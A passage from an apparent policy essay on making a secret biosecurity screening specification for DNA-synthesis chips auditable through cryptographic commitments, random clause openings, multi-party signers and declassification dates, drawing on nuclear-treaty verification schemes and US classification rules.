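Every clause has its own salt, as in the scheme for redacted court documents. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) is an internet standard for this technique, intended mainly for digital identity documents. It lets people prove their nationality, for example, without showing their address. The standard also requires the signer to hide the original order of the hashed items. The Board does this by sorting its 200 hashes alphabetically, so that nobody can guess a clause's subject from its neighbours. The clause number inside each hash still fixes the true order.

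A Merkle tree joins all 240 clauses under the clause root. Someone who receives one clause and its salt needs at most eight more hashes, or 256 bytes, to check it against the root. A chip receives all the clauses and salts in encrypted form, recalculates the root, and checks the signatures and the log before it enforces anything.

### What the header gives away

Suppose a journal describes a new way to make a toxin on 1 March. Three days later, the Board logs version 7, which has 200 hidden clauses, one more than version 6. A reader can guess that the extra clause concerns the article and that the method probably works. Some laboratories will not have installed version 7 yet, so an attacker who reads the log also learns to act before they do.

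| What readers see | What they may infer | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The event that prompted the change | Publish on four fixed days a year | Urgent changes wait up to three months |
| Number of hidden clauses | That the Board added one | Add dummy clauses | Outsiders cannot count the real ones |
| A quick replacement | A mistake in the last version | Log a new entry on every fixed day, even if nothing has changed | Outsiders cannot count real revisions |
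| Reviewers' names | The subject, if one is a botulism expert | Use the same panel for every entry | The panel may lack the right expert |
| Size of the chips' download | A long list of sequences | Make every download the same size | Some wasted bandwidth |

Batching can delay urgent safety fixes, because the chips accept only logged specifications. The Board could create an emergency route that lets chips enforce a version before its entry is public, but outsiders would then be unable to see the Board's most hurried approvals.

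Fett and colleagues recommend making a dummy by hashing a random number, which the signer never opens. That works for an identity document, but it would let the Board claim that an awkward real clause was a dummy. Each of the Board's dummy clauses should therefore be a commitment to the word "dummy", which the Board can open to a reviewer on request.

The White House order lets officials leave out a marking if it would reveal classified information. In a log, the same exception would let the Board blank out any awkward field, so the reviewers should have to confirm that each blank is necessary.

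### A precedent from nuclear treaties

The idea of committing to a whole document and opening it in stages comes from arms control. In disarmament talks, the United States would want a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea would fear that the list would be used for targeting if the talks failed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposed that the country commit to the full list at the start and reveal it in stages.

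1. North Korea lays a grid over its map, with one point for every minute of latitude and longitude. This gives 151,200 points.
2. Each point has its own place in a Merkle tree. The entry there is a commitment, either to a description of a nuclear site or to a statement that there is no site.
3. North Korea hands over only the root, which would fit on a slip of paper.
4. As the talks progress, it opens one site at a time. Inspectors visit the site and compare it with the description.
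5. If the Americans suspect another site, they name its coordinates, and North Korea proves whether it declared a site there. A declared site waits for a later inspection. An undeclared one needs a special inspection straight away.

Only 100 to 200 sites were expected, so nearly all the entries would be marked "nothing here". Opening one reveals nothing about the rest. North Korea also has a reason to declare everything at the start, because the Americans might find an undeclared site by satellite.

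The outer layer of each description gives the site's type, location and status, along with a hash of an inner layer that lists the warheads and nuclear material. North Korea could open the outer layer first and the inner one just before an inspection.

Philippe and colleagues also put a random number from the other side into each commitment, which proves that North Korea made it after receiving the number. The Board could do the same with a random number that somebody else publishes on the morning of 4 March. If the log's root covered the entry by that evening, anyone who later saw an opened clause would know the commitment's date to within a day, without relying on the Board's records. They still would not know when the Board wrote the text.

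*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) reports that the physicist Richard Garwin suggested cryptographic commitments for arms control as early as 1990, to verify troop deployments in Europe. The paper proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would track individual warheads using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

The Board can borrow the layers and the grid. The outer layer of a clause might be "refuses jobs that split a toxin gene into harmless-looking pieces", and the inner layer would contain the exact pattern. The Board can replace the map with a public catalogue of viruses and toxins, with one commitment for each family. Each commitment records which clauses cover that family, or that none does. A critic who suspects the Board has forgotten a family can name it, and the Board must open that commitment to a reviewer.

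A reviewer can compare the specification with a chip's behaviour by sending the chip a job that contains the forbidden pattern while its synthesiser is disconnected. If the chip refuses the job, it is enforcing that part of the clause. The test cannot show whether the pattern covers every dangerous variant, and outside observation cannot reveal a missing clause.

### Opening clauses at random

North Korea might prefer to open its least sensitive sites first, but Philippe and colleagues note that inspectors would gain more confidence by picking sites at random. The Board would likewise be tempted to show reviewers its best clauses.

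*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) describes how a country could let chance choose what gets checked, without inspectors. A country with 300 missile silos promises to keep 200 of them empty and publishes a hash for each entry in its secret list of empty silos. Every six months, a public random number selects two entries, which the country reveals. It then shows that one of the two silos is empty, in view of commercial satellites. The random number could come from a lottery or from the University of Chile, which produces one from sources such as earthquake signals and Santiago's bus data. After ten years, the country would have shown only 20 silos to be empty.

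The country opens two entries, which is meant to discourage it from listing the same silo twice. Patton and Podvig acknowledge that this check is weak. If 50 silos appeared twice among the 200 entries, the chance of drawing a matching pair in one check would be about 1 in 400. The grid for North Korea avoids this problem because each place has only one entry.

The Board uses a public random number as follows.

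1. The header announces a time for the draw, such as noon on 1 June.
2. At noon, anyone can take the public random number R and calculate H(R ‖ 1), H(R ‖ 2) and so on. The remainder after dividing each result by 200 picks a position in the list of hidden clauses. Repeats do not count.
3. The Board opens the first 20 clauses picked in this way to a reviewer.
4. The reviewer checks them against the log and publishes a verdict without revealing the text.

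Suppose that three of the 200 clauses are bad. The reviewer misses all of them if they are among the 180 clauses that the draw leaves closed. The chance of this is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) ≈ 0.73

so the reviewer has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one bad clause.

| Clauses opened | Chance of seeing at least one of 3 bad clauses | Chance of seeing a single bad clause |
|---|---|---|
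| 20 | 27% | 10% |
| 60 | 66% | 30% |
| 100 | 88% | 50% |
| 126 | 95% | 63% |

If the three reviewers each read a different set of 20 clauses, together they have a 66% chance of seeing a bad clause, but none of them learns more than a tenth of the hidden text. Dummy clauses lower the odds if they count towards the number opened. With 100 dummies, the chance is 19% for 20 openings and 49% for 60. If the reviewers skip the dummies and keep drawing until they have read 20 or 60 real clauses, the odds return to 27% and 66%.

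These figures assume that reviewers recognise a bad clause when they read it. If they notice only half of the bad clauses, the chance of finding at least one with 60 openings falls from 66% to 39%. Some faults also appear only when two clauses are read together. One clause might require a gene to be refused "except in registered strains", while another defines registered strains so broadly that anything qualifies. The chance that 60 openings include both is only 9%, and the two clauses might go to different reviewers. The Board should therefore open to the same reviewer every definition that a drawn clause relies on.

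The Board must not be able to refuse to open a drawn clause. If it could hold back three clauses from each draw as "too sensitive", it could always hold back the three bad ones. It must also not be able to cancel the draw by withdrawing the specification after seeing which clauses were drawn.

### Signers, stored copies and a baseline

The rest of the design compensates for weaknesses in the random draw. The chips accept version 7 only if all three signers have approved it, so a thief with the Board's key cannot approve anything alone. Each signer has to read all 240 clauses and calculate the root from its own copy, because a signer who approves unread text protects only against key theft. If a later version needed only two signatures, the log should also show who refused, because a refusal by the university would be worth investigating even if the university could not give its reasons.

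The reviewers keep copies so that the Board cannot lose the text. The Board encrypts each hidden clause and its salt with a separate key. It gives every reviewer the whole encrypted specification and splits each key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. When the draw picks a clause for Lindqvist, Adeyemi sends her his share of that key. She combines it with her own share, decrypts the clause from her copy, and compares it with the log.

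The draw therefore tests the stored copies as well as the clauses. If the Board had handed over meaningless data, the first draw would expose it. However, any two reviewers working together can read everything, and so can a thief who breaks into two reviewers' computers. Requiring all three shares would make this harder, but losing one share would then make the copies useless.

The Board also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the specification requires refusal of everything on a public baseline, such as a list of well-known pathogens. Unlike a random draw, the proof covers all the clauses and how they combine.

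Hash functions weaken with age, which is another risk for commitments that stay closed for decades. Researchers had expected for years to find two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, and eventually did. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions so that the commitment stays binding if at least one of them remains secure. If doubts arise about a function, the Board could log new hashes of the same clauses under a newer one.

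### Opening dates for classified and hazard-revealing clauses

On 4 March 2040, the Board must open the hidden clauses or publish a reason for keeping them closed. US classification law has a similar rule. Under the White House order, "No information may remain classified indefinitely", and officials must normally set a declassification date up to 25 years away. At 25 years, historically valuable records become public automatically unless they fall under a listed exemption. An agency that wants an exemption must apply at least a year ahead, describe the information, explain why it should stay secret and normally propose a new date.

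An appeals panel of senior officials and experts decides on the exemptions. In August, the Information Security Oversight Office published a list of all the exemptions the panel had approved (ISOO, 2026). Publishing a reason for each extension would be a small further step.

But the same panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, more than half of them because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under new procedures from ISOO (2026), the panel can send such a case back, which gives an agency that failed to answer a request within a year another year. The document stays secret throughout, so the agency has little reason to hurry.

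The order has a better rule for records that one agency refers to another. If the second agency does not decide within a year, its objection lapses and the information becomes public. The Board's log could treat a missed date the same way, but the right consequence depends on why a clause is secret.

Suppose version 8 adds 12 classified clauses, based on police intelligence, that reveal how the police recognise a smuggling ring's orders. Once the police have arrested the ring's members, publishing the clauses may do little harm. If the Board misses the opening date for these clauses and gives no reason, the reviewers should be free to publish them.

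Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that a June order told US agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for deciding which AI models are capable enough for voluntary government review before release. If the agencies logged a commitment to each version of the process, companies could see at once whether it had changed in the week before a release. When the agencies opened the commitments years later, the public could check whether a change had favoured anyone.

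The 200 hazard-revealing clauses should not be published automatically after a missed deadline. A method for disguising a toxin gene may be as dangerous in 2080 as in 2030, so automatic publication would put the public at risk because of the Board's mistake. The White House order similarly exempts key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction from automatic release at 50 years, although keeping them secret beyond 75 years requires a new approval from the panel.

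For these clauses, the date in the header should trigger a new review instead of publication. New reviewers, not chosen by the Board, would decide which clauses are still dangerous. Some will have become harmless because scientists have published the same information or laboratories have found a defence. For the rest, the Board could open the outer layer and keep the exact pattern closed. The public may never see the inner layer, so any check on it depends permanently on the signers, the reviewers and the baseline proof.

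### A hidden exemption

Suppose clause 212 refuses a family of toxin genes unless the job carries a code that only the Board's own laboratory knows. The other two signers should notice this when they read the clause. If they miss it but the public list includes that toxin family, the baseline proof will fail, like the one for the pump with a secret code.

If the family is not on the list, the random draw may still include clause 212, with a 30% chance over sixty openings. Test jobs will not help because the reviewers do not know the code.

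The Board could do the same damage by leaving the toxin family out of the specification, and a random draw would not detect this because there would be no clause to pick. The commitments for the public catalogue would reveal the gap only if the catalogue included that family and someone asked about it. The design would not catch an exemption in the chip's own software, because the log covers only the specification.

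### A document destroyed before its opening date

In 2039, the Board announces that a fire has destroyed its only copy of version 7. The log holds only hashes of the hidden clauses, and the chips deleted the text and salts when a later version replaced version 7.

The reviewers' copies solve this because two reviewers can rebuild the keys, decrypt all 200 clauses and check each one against the log. Earlier draws will have shown that the copies are probably complete, though the sample might have missed a few damaged clauses.

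The copies are safe only if the Board cannot take them back. A government can order people to return classified documents, and if it recovered all three reviewers' copies, nothing in the design could restore the text. Outsiders would know that the government had destroyed an approval and the date that approval took effect. Keeping one copy in another country would prevent this loss, but a government is unlikely to allow that for its most secret clauses.

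### Secrecy used to avoid embarrassment

One of the 12 classified clauses in version 8 requires the chip to screen certain jobs twice. The clause also records the reason, which is that the Board approved a faulty filter in version 5 and 14 dangerous orders got through. The clause reveals nothing about the smuggling ring, and the Board has classified it to hide its own mistake.

The White House order forbids officials to classify information to hide breaches of the law or administrative errors, or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". This rule has little effect unless somebody independent reads the document. In 1948 a US Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia, killing nine people, and three of the widows sued. The government refused to hand over the accident report, saying it would expose military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading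 the report. The report became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment on board. An appeals court still declined to find that the government had lied, because the government might have meant to protect information about the aircraft itself.

The baseline proof would not catch the Board, because the clause makes the specification stricter. The other signers might stay quiet if they had approved version 5 too. The random draw is more likely to catch it, especially if the reviewers sample the classified clauses separately. Opening six of the 12 classified clauses gives a 50% chance of picking the embarrassing one. The reviewer could then say publicly that one clause does not fit its ground for secrecy, without revealing what it contains. The White House order gives people with authorised access a similar right to challenge a classification,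 and forbids retribution against them.

If no reviewer draws the clause, the public will still see it on the opening date, though perhaps after the people responsible have retired. The Board could prevent that by labelling the clause hazard-revealing, since clauses with that label may never be opened. The public would then depend on a reviewer drawing the clause, or on the new reviewers in 2040 noticing that it contains no hazard.
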